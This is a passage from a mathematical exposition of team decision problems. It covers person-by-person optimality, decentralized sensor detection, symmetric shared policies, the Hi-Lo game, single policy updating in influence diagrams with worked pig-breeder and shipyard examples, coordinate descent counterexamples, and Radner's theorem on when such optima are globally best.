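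Person-by-person optimality does not limit how much a team can lose relative to the best joint strategy. Suppose the 0.5 in the example is replaced by a small positive number $\varepsilon$. Both choosing 0 is still person-by-person optimal and a local maximum, because the team gets nothing if only one member switches. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the team gets a thousandth of what it could have. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the local maximum becomes narrower, since a member prefers 1 as soon as the other chooses it with probability above $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, but it exists for every positive $\varepsilon$.

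### One person with several policies

So far each member has held one policy. Suppose instead that one person makes both decisions in the two-person example but cannot make one depend on the other. "Both 0" still passes if we check each policy separately, but the person can get 1 instead of 0.5 by changing both at once. Person-by-person optimality in Marschak and Radner's sense requires each member's whole set of policies to be the best reply to everyone else's. Detwarasiti and Shachter distinguish this from what they call 1-stability, the weaker requirement that no change to a single policy helps.

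Whether a strategy passes the stronger test depends on who holds which decisions. Suppose a team makes three yes-or-no decisions, with no observations. It gets 1 if all three are yes, 0.5 if all three are no, 0.6 if only the first two are yes, and 0 otherwise. From "all no", changing any single decision reduces the payoff to 0. If one employee holds the first two decisions, they can raise the payoff to 0.6 by changing both, and the holder of the third decision can then raise it to 1. If one employee instead holds the first and third decisions, changing both gives 0, so the team stays at 0.5.

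A local maximum is therefore guaranteed to be optimal only against changes to one policy at a time. If one person makes both decisions in the two-person example, "both 0" is a local maximum in the space of randomized policies, because small changes to the two policies lower expected utility, but it is not person-by-person optimal. If that person could toss one coin to choose between whole plans, giving even a small probability to "both 1" would raise expected utility.

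In Witsenhausen's model, each decision maker acts only once, so the person-by-person test checks changes to one policy at a time. Even if a plan passes, an employee who acts more than once may still be able to improve it alone by changing several policies together.

### Sensors that report to a fusion center

Every optimal strategy must satisfy the condition, so it can narrow the search, even though it cannot prove that a strategy is the best. The standard example is decentralized detection. Several sensors each take a measurement and send a short message, often a single bit, to a fusion center, which decides between two hypotheses, such as whether an aircraft is present or absent. The aim is to minimize an expected cost, usually the probability of a wrong decision. In his review *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis credits R. R. Tenney and N. R. Sandell with the first study of the problem,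 in 1981.

In principle a sensor could use any function from measurements to messages. Fix the rules of the fusion center and the other sensors, and let $c_j(d)$ be the expected cost when hypothesis $H_j$ is true and the sensor sends message $d$. Assume that the measurements are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. The sensor's measurement $y$ then gives no further clue to what the others will send, so $c_j(d)$ does not depend on $y$. The best message minimizes

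$$c_1(d) + L(y)\,\frac{P(H_2)}{P(H_1)}\,c_2(d), \qquad L(y) = \frac{P(y \mid H_2)}{P(y \mid H_1)}.$$

For each message this is a straight line in the likelihood ratio $L(y)$, which measures how strongly the measurement favors $H_2$. Two straight lines cross at most once. A sensor with two messages can therefore do no better than send message 2 when $L(y)$ is above some threshold and message 1 when it is below. If message 2 is the cheaper one under $H_2$ and the dearer one under $H_1$, the threshold is

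$$t = \frac{P(H_1)\,[c_1(2) - c_1(1)]}{P(H_2)\,[c_2(1) - c_2(2)]}.$$

With $n$ possible measurements, a sensor can assign one of two messages to each measurement in $2^n$ ways, but at most $n+1$ thresholds produce different assignments. If the measurement is continuous, restricting the sensor to thresholds means choosing a single number instead of a whole function from measurements to messages.

The numbers $c_j(d)$ depend on what the other sensors do, so each threshold depends on all the others and we have to solve the equations together. They can have several solutions. The best threshold strategy is one of them, but finding it requires comparing their costs. Tsitsiklis knew of no sufficient condition for optimality when he wrote the review, and he warned that a person-by-person optimal threshold strategy might not even be locally optimal, because a small change in several thresholds at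 once might lower the cost.

Tenney and Sandell's argument also assumes that the measurements are independent given the hypothesis. Without that assumption, the best reply may not be a threshold rule. The best reply can also change form when sensors learn from one another. In a sequential version of the problem, each sensor chooses when to stop measuring and announce a decision. If the other sensors never see that decision and their policies are fixed, the sensor has an ordinary one-person problem, and its best policy is to keep measuring while its belief lies between two thresholds. *Decentralized Detection with Signaling* (2010) shows that when sensors observe one another's decisions, a two-threshold rule may no longer be optimal.

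Identical sensors may need different thresholds, as Tenney and Sandell showed with a two-sensor example. The penalty is 0 if both sensors report the true hypothesis, 1 if one is wrong and a much larger number if both are. If the penalty for two errors is large enough, the sensors should be set so that their reports always differ, which requires different thresholds. The penalty is then always 1, but the larger one is avoided.

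That cost function is rather contrived. Tsitsiklis (1988), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, found an example in which the cost is simply the fusion center's probability of error. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and each of two sensors reads 1, 2 or 3. Under $H_1$ the probabilities of the three readings are 4/5, 1/5 and 0, and under $H_2$ they are 1/3 each. A sensor has two useful threshold rules. Rule A sends message 1 only after a reading of 1, while rule B sends it after a reading of 1 or 2. The fusion center makes the best use of the two messages, and the probabilities of error are as follows. (Tsitsiklis reports only the best of them, and Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, work out the rest.)

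| | Sensor 2 uses A | Sensor 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 uses A | 53/225 ≈ 0.236 | 19/90 ≈ 0.211 |
| Sensor 1 uses B | 19/90 ≈ 0.211 | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 |

The best strategy uses one rule of each kind, and the fusion center decides for $H_1$ only if both messages are 1. Neither identical pair is person-by-person optimal, because one sensor can reduce the error by switching to the other rule.

A bad strategy can still pass the test. Suppose that both sensors always send message 1 and the fusion center always decides for $H_1$. The error is 1/2. Neither sensor can reduce it by sending informative messages, because the fusion center ignores them, and the fusion center cannot reduce it by using the messages, because they carry no information. A small joint change does reduce the error. Let one sensor send message 2 with probability $s$ after a reading of 3, which never occurs under $H_1$, and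 let the fusion center respond to that message by deciding for $H_2$ with probability $r$. The error falls by $rs/6$, so this person-by-person optimum is not a local optimum.

Tsitsiklis reports in the review that, in numerical experiments with two hypotheses, requiring all sensors to use the same rule often led to little or no loss in performance. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, prove that there is no loss for two sensors detecting a known signal in Gaussian noise. For large numbers of sensors, the probability of error falls exponentially, and Tsitsiklis's 1988 paper compares strategies by the rate at which it falls. With two hypotheses and one-bit messages, a single threshold shared by all sensors achieves the best rate in the limit. This result makes computation much easier, because evaluating the error of one strategy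 for $N$ sensors requires adding up $2^N$ terms when the thresholds differ but only $N+1$ when they are equal.

Sanjari and colleagues observe that most studies in this field adopt person-by-person optimality as their standard because finding the best joint design is so complex. They aim for global optimality instead, and prove that an optimal strategy exists for any finite number of sensors. Earlier results on threshold rules had assumed that one exists.

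### Teams whose members share one policy

Team members sometimes have to use the same rule, because a firm writes one set of instructions for everybody in a job or because the members are copies of one program. Suppose Tsitsiklis's two sensors must run the same program, but each can privately randomize, choosing rule A with probability $x$. The fusion center learns which rule each sensor has drawn. Sanjari and colleagues calculate an error of 0.22 for $x = 1/2$. The error is lowest at $x = 5/16$, where it is about 0.219. This is better than having both sensors always use the same one of the two rules, but worse than 0.211.

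Expected utility is not linear in a shared policy, because the same probabilities appear once for each member, so the earlier proof that local maxima are person-by-person optimal does not apply. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) shows that the conclusion still holds for symmetric teams, in which swapping members leaves the payoff unchanged. In such a team, if no small change to the shared policy helps, no member can gain by switching alone to any other policy.

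To see why, suppose that one member could gain $g$ by switching to some action. Let all $n$ members shift a small probability $t$ to that action. The chance that exactly one of them acts differently as a result is roughly proportional to $t$, and the chance that two or more do is at most proportional to $t^2$. By symmetry, each member's shift contributes about $tg$, so the team gains about $ntg$. For small enough $t$ this outweighs anything that happens when several members switch together. The shared policy was therefore not a local optimum. (The full theorem also covers teams in which only some members are interchangeable.)

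In the sensor example, if each sensor chooses rule A with probability 5/16, the other has the same error with A as with B, so neither can reduce the error alone.

Emmons and colleagues give an example with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff, which we are again maximizing, is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If each taxi independently drives to work with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1.5 when $p = 1/2$. If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other cannot improve the expected payoff. If each group instead needs both taxis, tossing coins is still an equilibrium but is the worst shared policy, so here too equilibrium does not imply local optimality.

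By the theorem, a training method that finds a local optimum among policies shared by all agents has found a Nash equilibrium. This holds approximately if the method only comes close to a local optimum or if the agents' payoffs differ slightly. But at such an equilibrium, training one agent further while freezing the rest cannot raise the common payoff, so any improvement requires changing at least two agents.

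Team members who share a locally optimal policy can often do better by changing their policies in different ways. If the taxis' probabilities of driving to work are $1/2 + a$ and $1/2 + b$, expected utility is $1.5 - 2ab$, so the team gains when one probability rises and the other falls. The best shared policy, $a = b = 0$, is therefore a saddle point in the larger space where the taxis' policies may differ. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, except in games with certain ties, a locally optimal shared policy is also a local maximum among all joint strategies if and only if it is deterministic.

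A deterministic shared policy can be stable without being the best. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose $a$, $b$ or $c$. They get 1 if all choose $a$, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the others choose $c$, and nothing otherwise. Robots that share a policy and aim for the second outcome succeed at most about 39 percent of the time, by each choosing $b$ with probability 1/10 and $c$ otherwise. Their best shared policy is therefore to choose $a$, and no small joint change improves on it.

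Emmons and colleagues tested how often the best shared policy is randomized by generating 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched each game with a standard optimizer and a model of how populations evolve, running each method from ten random starts. In games with random payoffs, the best policy found was randomized, and hence unstable, in 36 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the size of the game. In games where the highest payoffs come from everyone choosing the same action, the best policy found was always deterministic. Since random payoffs are not a sample of real team problems, the percentages show that instability can be common but don't measure how common it is in practice.

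A single run reached the best known policy up to 93 percent of the time in small random games, but as little as 24 percent of the time in harder ones. The best of ten runs reached it at least 87 percent of the time. Computing the true optimum was too hard, so the best known policy is the best of the twenty attempts on each game, and these figures may overstate how often the methods found the true optimum.

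### Hi-Lo

Economists and philosophers call the two-person example Hi-Lo, with Hi for 1 and Lo for 0. Nearly everyone thinks Hi is the rational choice, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the idea that each player makes the best reply to the other.

Best-reply reasoning gives a player only a conditional instruction, to choose Hi if the other player will choose it with probability above 1/3. The other player's choice depends in turn on what they expect the first player to do, and so on without end. Assuming that both are rational, and that both know it, does not settle the choice. Two rational players who each expect the other to choose Lo are right to choose Lo, so the worse equilibrium meets every requirement that the theory places on an individual.

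The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach concluded that each player must be asking "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?" In their theory of team reasoning, each player identifies the best pair of choices and does his or her part in it. The pair optimizes as a unit, so "both Lo" is simply a worse option. This explanation is also incomplete, because doing one's part makes sense only if the other player is likely to reason in the same way. Bacharach therefore developed a version in which members allow for the chance that others do not.

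John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten still treated players as reasoning individually, but added a principle for choosing among equilibria. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), they held that rational players will not settle on one equilibrium if another gives all of them more. This payoff-dominance principle selects Hi. Defenders of team reasoning object that the principle gives the right answer but gives an individual no reason to act on it, because it ranks outcomes for the players together. The objection seems sound for best-reply reasoning. Harsanyi later replaced payoff dominance with risk dominance, which compares how much players lose by deviating from each equilibrium. Risk dominance also favors Hi, where a player who deviates alone loses 1 rather than 0.5.

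Most people choose Hi in experiments, but this does not settle how they reason. A player who expects the other to pick at random will choose Hi, because 1/2 is more than 1/3, and so will a player who expects the other to reason this way. Researchers have therefore turned to coordination games in which this step-by-step guessing and team reasoning lead to different choices. Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden reported two such experiments in 2010, one strongly supporting team reasoning and the other supporting step-by-step guessing, and concluded that the way people reason depends on the setting. Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Catherine Lawrence (2014) found that simple guessing about the other player was the most common pattern, especially in complicated games, but that some players reasoned as a team.

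Members of a team in Marschak and Radner's sense do not face this puzzle, because they can agree beforehand on the best strategy they know of. They can still end up at "both Lo" if they look for that strategy by changing one policy at a time.

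## Improving one policy at a time: the method and its guarantees

The calculation that checks a strategy also shows how to improve it. If a member's action after some observation does not maximize $G_i(y_i,a_i)$, the team gains when the member switches to one that does. Policy-by-policy improvement makes such switches one decision at a time. Lauritzen and Nilsson developed single policy updating, the standard form of this method for LIMIDs. It is still the default algorithm in Hugin, a program for solving influence diagrams, as Terho, Oliveira and colleagues note in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026).

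### A single update

The method can start from any strategy, including a random one, and takes the decisions in some order. Madsen and Nilsson (2001), in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, divide each update into three steps:

1. Retract the current policy for decision $i$ and leave all the others as they are.
2. Compute $G_i(y_i,a_i)$ for every observation and action, and for each observation choose the action with the largest value.
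3. Put the new policy in place and go on to the next decision.

The method therefore chooses the next decision's policy based on the new policy, not the old one. Each cycle covers every decision once, and the method repeats the cycle until a whole cycle brings no gain.

### How message passing keeps each step cheap

Nearly all the computation goes into $G_i$, which is a sum over every combination of the other variables. The pig breeder's problem, with four months of health, three tests and three treatments, has ten two-valued variables, which give 1,024 combinations. With twelve treatments, it would have more than 137 billion.

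Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this sum by grouping the variables into small overlapping clusters and linking the clusters in a tree. If a variable appears in two clusters, it also appears in every cluster on the path between them. A message along a link is a small table that summarizes everything on one side of the link. For example, the breeder can choose the treatment in the third month knowing only how likely the pig is to be ill by then and what a healthy or an ill pig will fetch in the fourth month.

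After an update, most of these tables are still correct. Only those on the path from the updated decision's cluster to the next decision's cluster need recomputing, so a full round of messages is necessary only once.

How much this saves depends on the diagram. When the breeder keeps no records, no cluster needs more than three variables, however many months the problem covers. With full records, a single cluster has to hold every test and treatment, and its table doubles in size with each one. Parallel decisions can also require a large cluster. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023) describes agents who each read their own sensor and decide whether to counteract an unknown load. The probability of failure depends on all their actions, so one cluster must contain them all.

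### The pig breeder's three decisions

A healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner after the fourth month and an ill one for 300. An injection costs 100. The test detects the disease in 80 percent of ill pigs and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of healthy ones. A pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.1, and after that its health depends on the month before.

| | Ill next month if not injected | Ill next month if injected |
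|---|---|---|
| Healthy now | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ill now | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Without records, the breeder has four deterministic policies each month: never treat, always treat, treat only after a positive test ("direct"), or treat only after a negative one ("reverse"). Lauritzen and Nilsson start by deciding each injection with a coin toss, which earns an expected 644 kroner. They then update the decisions one at a time, starting with the last.

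By the third month, a pig that has had random treatment is ill with probability 0.26. A positive test raises this to 0.74 and a negative one lowers it to 0.07. If $p$ is the probability of illness after the test, an injection changes the expected profit by

$$700\,(0.1 + 0.3p) - 100 = 210p - 30,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 1/7. The breeder should therefore treat only after a positive test, and expected profit rises to 667.

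In the second month an injection is worth less, because the third month offers another chance to treat. A pig that is ill in the third month is now worth only 343 kroner less than a healthy one, so an injection pays only if $p$ is above about 0.64. A positive test gives $p = 0.67$, so direct treatment is again the best policy, but by a small margin. Expected profit rises to 690 kroner.

In the first month, a pig that will be healthy the following month is now worth 204 kroner more than one that will be ill. Even if the pig were certainly ill, an injection would gain about 82 kroner and costs 100, so the breeder should never treat. This brings expected profit to 727 kroner. Another cycle changes nothing, so the method stops.

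Lauritzen and Nilsson checked this result against the other deterministic strategies. There are 64 deterministic strategies in all, but they needed to evaluate only the 16 that include direct treatment in the third month, because that policy is best whatever the breeder does earlier.

| Second month | First month: never | Direct | Reverse | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 724 | 716 | 662 | 655 |
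| Direct | 727 | 718 | 662 | 653 |
| Reverse | 682 | 673 | 615 | 605 |
| Always | 686 | 674 | 615 | 603 |

(For "reverse" in the first month and "direct" in the second, the published table has 585, but the probabilities above give 662. The conclusion is the same either way.)

"Never" is the best first-month policy in every row, and "direct" is the best second-month policy to go with it. So 727 is the most the breeder can earn without records, and the method will reach it from any start, though it may need more than one cycle. Suppose the breeder begins by always treating and again updates the last month first. The second-month policy becomes "never", because 655 is more than 653. The first-month policy then becomes "never" too, and the next cycle changes the second-month policy to "direct".

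With full records, the best strategy earns 729 kroner, only two more. The breeder then treats in the second month only after two positive tests, and in the third month after a positive test that month or positive tests in both earlier months.

*Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) points out that the pig problem is not soluble, so the method was not guaranteed to find the best strategy. Hankimaa and colleagues tried a variant of the method on 50 pig problems with six treatment decisions and randomly generated numbers, and it found the global optimum in all but one.

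### Why the method stops

Expected utility never falls during an update, because for each observation the new policy replaces a weighted average of the numbers $G_i(y_i,a_i)$ with the largest of them. If the method always chooses deterministic policies, every policy is deterministic after the first cycle. There are finitely many deterministic strategies, and the method can never return to one it has left for something better. Utility can therefore rise only finitely many times, and eventually a whole cycle passes without a gain. (The argument limits the number of cycles only by the number of strategies, which can be enormous.)

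If no policy changed during that last cycle, each policy was a best reply to the others when its turn came. The others are still the same, so changing any single policy cannot improve the strategy.

### Ties

A policy can also change without any gain if two actions tie. Lauritzen and Nilsson's method stops when utility is the same after two successive cycles, and they state that no single policy change can then improve the strategy. This can be false when actions tie. Suppose one member chooses $a$ or $a'$, the other chooses $b$ or $b'$, and the team's utility is as follows.

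| | $b$ | $b'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 2 |
| $a'$ | 1 | 1 |

The team starts at $(a,b)$. The first member gets 1 from either action and happens to switch to $a'$. The second member now also gets 1 from either action and switches to $b'$. Utility has stayed at 1 for a whole cycle, so the method stops at $(a',b')$, even though the first member could raise utility to 2 by going back to $a$.

Here another cycle would find the improvement. With three members, careless switching can go on forever. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and the team gets 1 if all three agree and nothing otherwise. They start at $(0,1,0)$ and update in turn. The first member sees that the other two disagree, so both actions are worth nothing, and switches to 1. The second member is then in the same position and switches to 0, and the third follows by switching to 1. The strategies run

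$$(0,1,0) \to (1,1,0) \to (1,0,0) \to (1,0,1) \to (0,0,1) \to (0,1,1) \to (0,1,0).$$

At every point one member is the odd one out and could win at once by switching, but it is never that member's turn.

The remedy is to keep the current policy whenever it is among the best. In the three-member example, the first member then stays at 0, and the second switches to 0 and wins. Under this rule every change strictly raises utility, so no strategy can recur. After finitely many changes, a cycle must pass without any, and by the argument above, no single policy change can improve the resulting strategy.

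Detwarasiti and Shachter build the rule into their algorithm, and Hankimaa and colleagues accept only strict improvements. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a similar result for problems that repeat over time, where the aim is to minimize a cost. The proof also works if a member finds only a better action, not the best one, as long as some member improves whenever one can. The paper also claims that without the rule the policies may cycle, but their costs still converge to the cost of some person-by-person optimal policy. This is true for two members but fails in the three-member loop, where utility stays at 0 although every deterministic person-by-person optimal strategy yields 1.

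Keeping the current policy when there is a tie can prevent the team from reaching a higher utility. In the table above, $(a',b)$ is person-by-person optimal with a utility of 1, and a team that starts there and follows the rule will stay there. If a member switched despite the tie, the team could then reach a utility of 2.

### When actions are quantities

Members who choose quantities can keep improving forever by smaller and smaller amounts. Mathematicians study this method as coordinate descent, which minimizes a cost over one variable (or block of variables) at a time, so lower costs are better in this subsection.

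Powell (1973), in *On search directions for minimization algorithms*, found differentiable costs of three variables for which the search approaches a closed loop. The slope of the cost does not shrink to zero on the loop, so the search is nowhere near a stationary point. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015) discusses one of these costs:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = -(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \max(|x_i|-1,\,0)^2.$$

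Suppose the method starts at $(-1-\varepsilon,\; 1+\varepsilon/2,\; -1-\varepsilon/4)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The best value of $x_1$ is just above 1 if $x_2+x_3$ is slightly positive and just below $-1$ if it is slightly negative. Here the sum is $\varepsilon/4$, so $x_1$ moves to $1+\varepsilon/8$. Then $x_2$ moves to $-1-\varepsilon/16$, $x_3$ to $1+\varepsilon/32$, and so on. The signs follow the same loop as the three members' choices above, with minus for 0 and plus for 1. Each variable is updated when the other two nearly cancel, so changing it barely lowers the cost. The cost falls at every step but only approaches 1, although it is $-3$ when all three variables equal 1.

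*Coordinate Descent Algorithms* explains that small perturbations destroy the loop and that updating the variables in random order should also escape it. The paper cites a proof that the method converges on non-convex costs if the best value of each variable, given the others, is always unique. Another remedy is to add a penalty for moving far from the current value, which in effect turns the rule about ties into a preference for keeping that value. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016) reports that this works on Powell's example.

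Convexity alone is not enough either. According to the primer, the method is sure to reach a stationary point if the cost is convex, has a continuous derivative and is strictly convex in each variable. If the cost has a kink, the method can stop too early. For two members with the convex cost $|x-y| + \tfrac12|x+y|$, neither can lower the cost by moving alone from $x=y=1$, but the minimum is at $x=y=0$. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) shows that the choices may never converge, even for smooth convex costs of two variables.

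### Updating everyone at once

With finitely many actions, the method cannot loop if it handles ties properly, but only because one policy changes at a time. In the two-person example, "both 1" is worth 1, "both 0" is worth 0.5 and a mismatch is worth 0. Suppose the first member currently chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If both update together, each switches to the other's current action, so they still mismatch. At the next update they switch back, and the cycle repeats. Utility stays at 0 forever, although either member could have raised it by switching alone.

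The proof fails because each member's $G_i$ holds the other policies fixed. The same endless exchange occurs whenever one member starts by choosing 1 with probability above 1/3 and the other with probability below 1/3.

### Where the search starts and who goes first

When the members of that team take turns, they always reach a person-by-person optimal strategy, but which one depends on where they start. Each member prefers 1 if the other chooses it with probability above 1/3. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the first and second members' probabilities of choosing 1. If the first member updates first, the starting value of $p$ usually has no effect, because the update discards it. The team ends at "both 1" if $q$ starts above 1/3 and at "both 0" if $q$ starts below 1/3. If the second member updates first, the outcome depends on $p$ in the same way.

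| Starting strategy | Utility if the first member goes first | Utility if the second member goes first |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1/2,\ q=1/2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $p=1,\ q=0$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $p=0,\ q=1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $p=1/4,\ q=1/4$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $p=1/3,\ q=1/3$ | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the last row, both members are indifferent and keep their policies, so the team stays at the saddle point. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar two-agent problem to show that the result depends on the starting policies and the order in which they are improved.

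The method also does not limit how much the team can lose, since "both 0" may be worth only a tiny $\varepsilon$ instead of 0.5. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, fewer starting values lead to "both 0". For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, only about a thousandth of them do, so a team that starts at random will rarely end there, though a team that starts there will never leave.

Lauritzen and Nilsson recommend a random starting strategy. One advantage is that every action then has some chance of occurring, so later members have to plan for all of them. Madsen and Nilsson note that in an ordinary influence diagram with perfect recall, it is enough to start with uniformly random policies and update each decision once, from last to first. When information is limited, a random start may not be enough. Liu and Ihler warn that the result depends heavily on the starting point and can be far from the best.

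In the shipyard problem, a random start often fails to lead to the best joint strategy. Detwarasiti and Shachter began with uniformly random policies and tried all six orders of updating. When they updated the East manager's policy first, the method reached the best possible expected utility, 11.3. In the other four orders, it stopped at 10.8.

In their version, each price is high or low. West's price is high with probability 1/4, and East's price matches it with probability 0.9. In the best strategy, the supervisor leaves the equipment where it is, East accepts only a high price, and West accepts only a low one. West rejects a high price because East's price is then usually high too, and with the equipment in place the firm earns 19 from East's ship alone but only 15 from both ships, since one of them has to go in the old dock.

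If West updates first, the East manager is still accepting and rejecting at random and may well turn down a good offer, so West does best to accept any price. East then chooses to accept only high prices, and the supervisor decides to move the equipment, which yields 10.8 instead of 10.7. If East updates first, West can count on East to accept a high price. With the equipment in place and a high price in the West, rejecting that price is then worth 17.1 to the firm, and accepting it is worth 14.6.

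Once the team is at 10.8, no member can improve the strategy alone. The supervisor would lose 0.1 by leaving the equipment in place, because West would still accept any price. West gains nothing by planning to reject high prices when the equipment stays, because the supervisor always moves it. If both made these changes together, the team would gain about 0.5.

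## When a person-by-person optimum is the best strategy

The pig breeder's updates end at the best strategy available without records, while the shipyard team often stops at 10.8 when it could reach 11.3. This shortfall does not arise in two broad classes of problem. In the first, members choose quantities, no action affects what anyone sees, and the cost function is smooth and convex. In the second, the team can choose its policies one after another, without knowing the later policies when it chooses each one.

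### Radner's theorem

Radner proved the main result for the first class in the 1962 version of *Team Decision Problems*. It concerns static teams that minimize an expected cost, so lower numbers are better until we return to influence diagrams. Write $u_i = \gamma_i(y_i)$ for the quantity that member $i$ chooses after seeing $y_i$, and $J(\gamma) = E[c(\omega, u_1, \dots, u_n)]$ for the expected cost of the strategy $\gamma$. As Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state the theorem, a strategy $\gamma^*$ is globally optimal under four conditions:

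1. In almost every state, the cost is convex and differentiable in all the actions together.
2. The expected cost is bounded below.
3. The expected cost is locally finite at $\gamma^*$.
4. $\gamma^*$ is stationary: its expected cost is finite and, for every member $i$, $E[\partial c/\partial u_i \mid y_i] = 0$ with probability 1.

For any other strategy with a finite expected cost, local finiteness requires that the expected cost stay finite when each member moves a small enough fraction of the way from $\gamma^*$ towards that strategy. The fraction can differ between members.

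Stationarity means no member can gain, to first order, by slightly adjusting an action after any observation. Because the cost is convex in each action, no member can gain by a large adjustment either, so a stationary strategy is person-by-person optimal.

To prove the theorem, compare $\gamma^*$ with any strategy $\gamma$ of finite cost, and let the whole team move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. Observations stay the same, so in each state the actions move along a straight line and the cost along that line is convex in $\alpha$. The expected cost, an average of these costs, is therefore convex too. Its slope at the start is

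$$\sum_i E\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial u_i}\,\big(\gamma_i(y_i) - \gamma_i^*(y_i)\big)\right] = \sum_i E\left[E\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial u_i}\,\Big|\, y_i\right]\big(\gamma_i(y_i) - \gamma_i^*(y_i)\big)\right] = 0.$$

The first equality holds because $y_i$ determines member $i$'s change. A convex function that starts with zero slope never decreases, so $J(\gamma) \ge J(\gamma^*)$.

Differentiability lets us write the slope of a joint change as a sum of one term per member. Local finiteness ensures each term is finite, so we can treat them separately.

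### Two power stations

Suppose two power stations have to meet an unexpected demand $x$, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Station $i$ sees $y_i = x + v_i$, where the errors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are also normal with variance 1 and are independent of $x$ and of each other. The team minimizes

$$E\big[(x - u_1 - u_2)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2\big].$$

It wants the two outputs to add up to the demand, but each output is costly. Setting the first station's conditional derivative to zero gives

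$$2u_1 = E[x \mid y_1] - E[u_2 \mid y_1].$$

Half the variance of a reading comes from $x$, so $E[x \mid y_1]$ and $E[y_2 \mid y_1]$ are both $y_1/2$. If the stations use the policies $u_1 = k_1y_1$ and $u_2 = k_2y_2$, the condition becomes $k_1 = (1-k_2)/4$ for the first station and $k_2 = (1-k_1)/4$ for the second. The only solution is $k_1 = k_2 = 0.2$.

By Radner's theorem, $u_i = 0.2y_i$ is the best of all strategies, including nonlinear ones. Its cost is 0.6, compared with 1 for doing nothing. Someone who saw both readings could reduce the cost to $5/9$, or about 0.556, so not sharing the readings adds about 0.044.

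Policy-by-policy improvement approaches this strategy quickly. For policies of this form, the expected cost is $(1-k_1-k_2)^2 + 3k_1^2 + 3k_2^2$.

| Update | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First station | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second station | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.6094 |
| First station | 0.2031 | 0.1875 | 0.6006 |
| Second station | 0.2031 | 0.1992 | 0.6000 |

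Each new coefficient is a quarter as far from 0.2 as the previous one, and on the opposite side of 0.2. The method also converges when the starting policy is nonlinear. After an update, a station's deviation from its optimal policy is minus half the conditional average of the other station's deviation. Averaging cannot increase the root-mean-square size of a deviation, so the updated station's deviation is at most half the size of the other station's.

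### When small changes have infinite cost

Local finiteness can fail even at the best strategy. Suppose both members see the same standard normal variable $y$, and the cost is $e^{(u_1+u_2)^2} + u_1^2 + u_2^2$. If both choose 0, the cost is always 1, the lowest possible. The strategy $u_1 = y^3$, $u_2 = -y^3$ has a finite expected cost of 31 because the two actions cancel in the exponent. If the members move different fractions of the way from zero to this strategy, however small, the actions no longer cancel and the expected cost is infinite. Local finiteness therefore fails at zero, and Radner's theorem does not apply there.

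Krainak, Speyer and Marcus (1982) relaxed this condition in *Static team problems*. One version of their result requires only that each member's term in the slope formula be finite for every alternative strategy of finite cost. In the example, the derivatives at zero are all zero, so this weaker condition holds. If the cost is also strictly convex, the optimal strategy is unique.

Their extension covers the exponential of a quadratic cost, which penalizes large errors far more heavily than the quadratic does. They show that when the state and observations are jointly normal, each member's best policy is affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of what that member sees. They had already studied this kind of cost for the nodes of a network in *A Decentralized Team Decision Problem with an Exponential Cost Criterion* (Speyer, Marcus and Krainak, 1980).

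Neither result covers teams with infinitely many members. Sanjari and Yüksel consider such teams when the cost is an average over members. One member's change of strategy doesn't affect that average, so every strategy of finite cost is person-by-person optimal. For instance, let member $i$'s share of the cost be $(x-\bar u)^2 + u_i^2$, where $\bar u$ is the average action and the readings are as before. If everyone chooses 0, the cost is 1 and nobody can change it alone, but it falls to $2/3$ if everyone switches to $y_i/3$.

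Sanjari and Yüksel avoid this difficulty by solving the problem for $N$ members and letting $N$ grow. In this example, the best coefficient for $N$ members is $N/(3N+1)$, which tends to $1/3$. They give conditions under which the limit is globally optimal for the infinite team, and show that all members of a symmetric convex team can use the same policy.

### Kinks in the cost

As we saw earlier, updating one member at a time can stop too early if a convex cost has kinks. A similar example shows where Radner's proof fails. Suppose two members see nothing and minimize

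$$|u_1+u_2| + 3|u_1-u_2|.$$

At $(1,1)$ the cost is 2. If one member lowers an action by a small amount $h$, the first term falls by $h$ but the second rises by $3h$. Raising it increases both terms. So neither member can improve the strategy alone, even though $(0,0)$ has cost 0. Every pair $(t,t)$ is person-by-person optimal, however large $t$ is.

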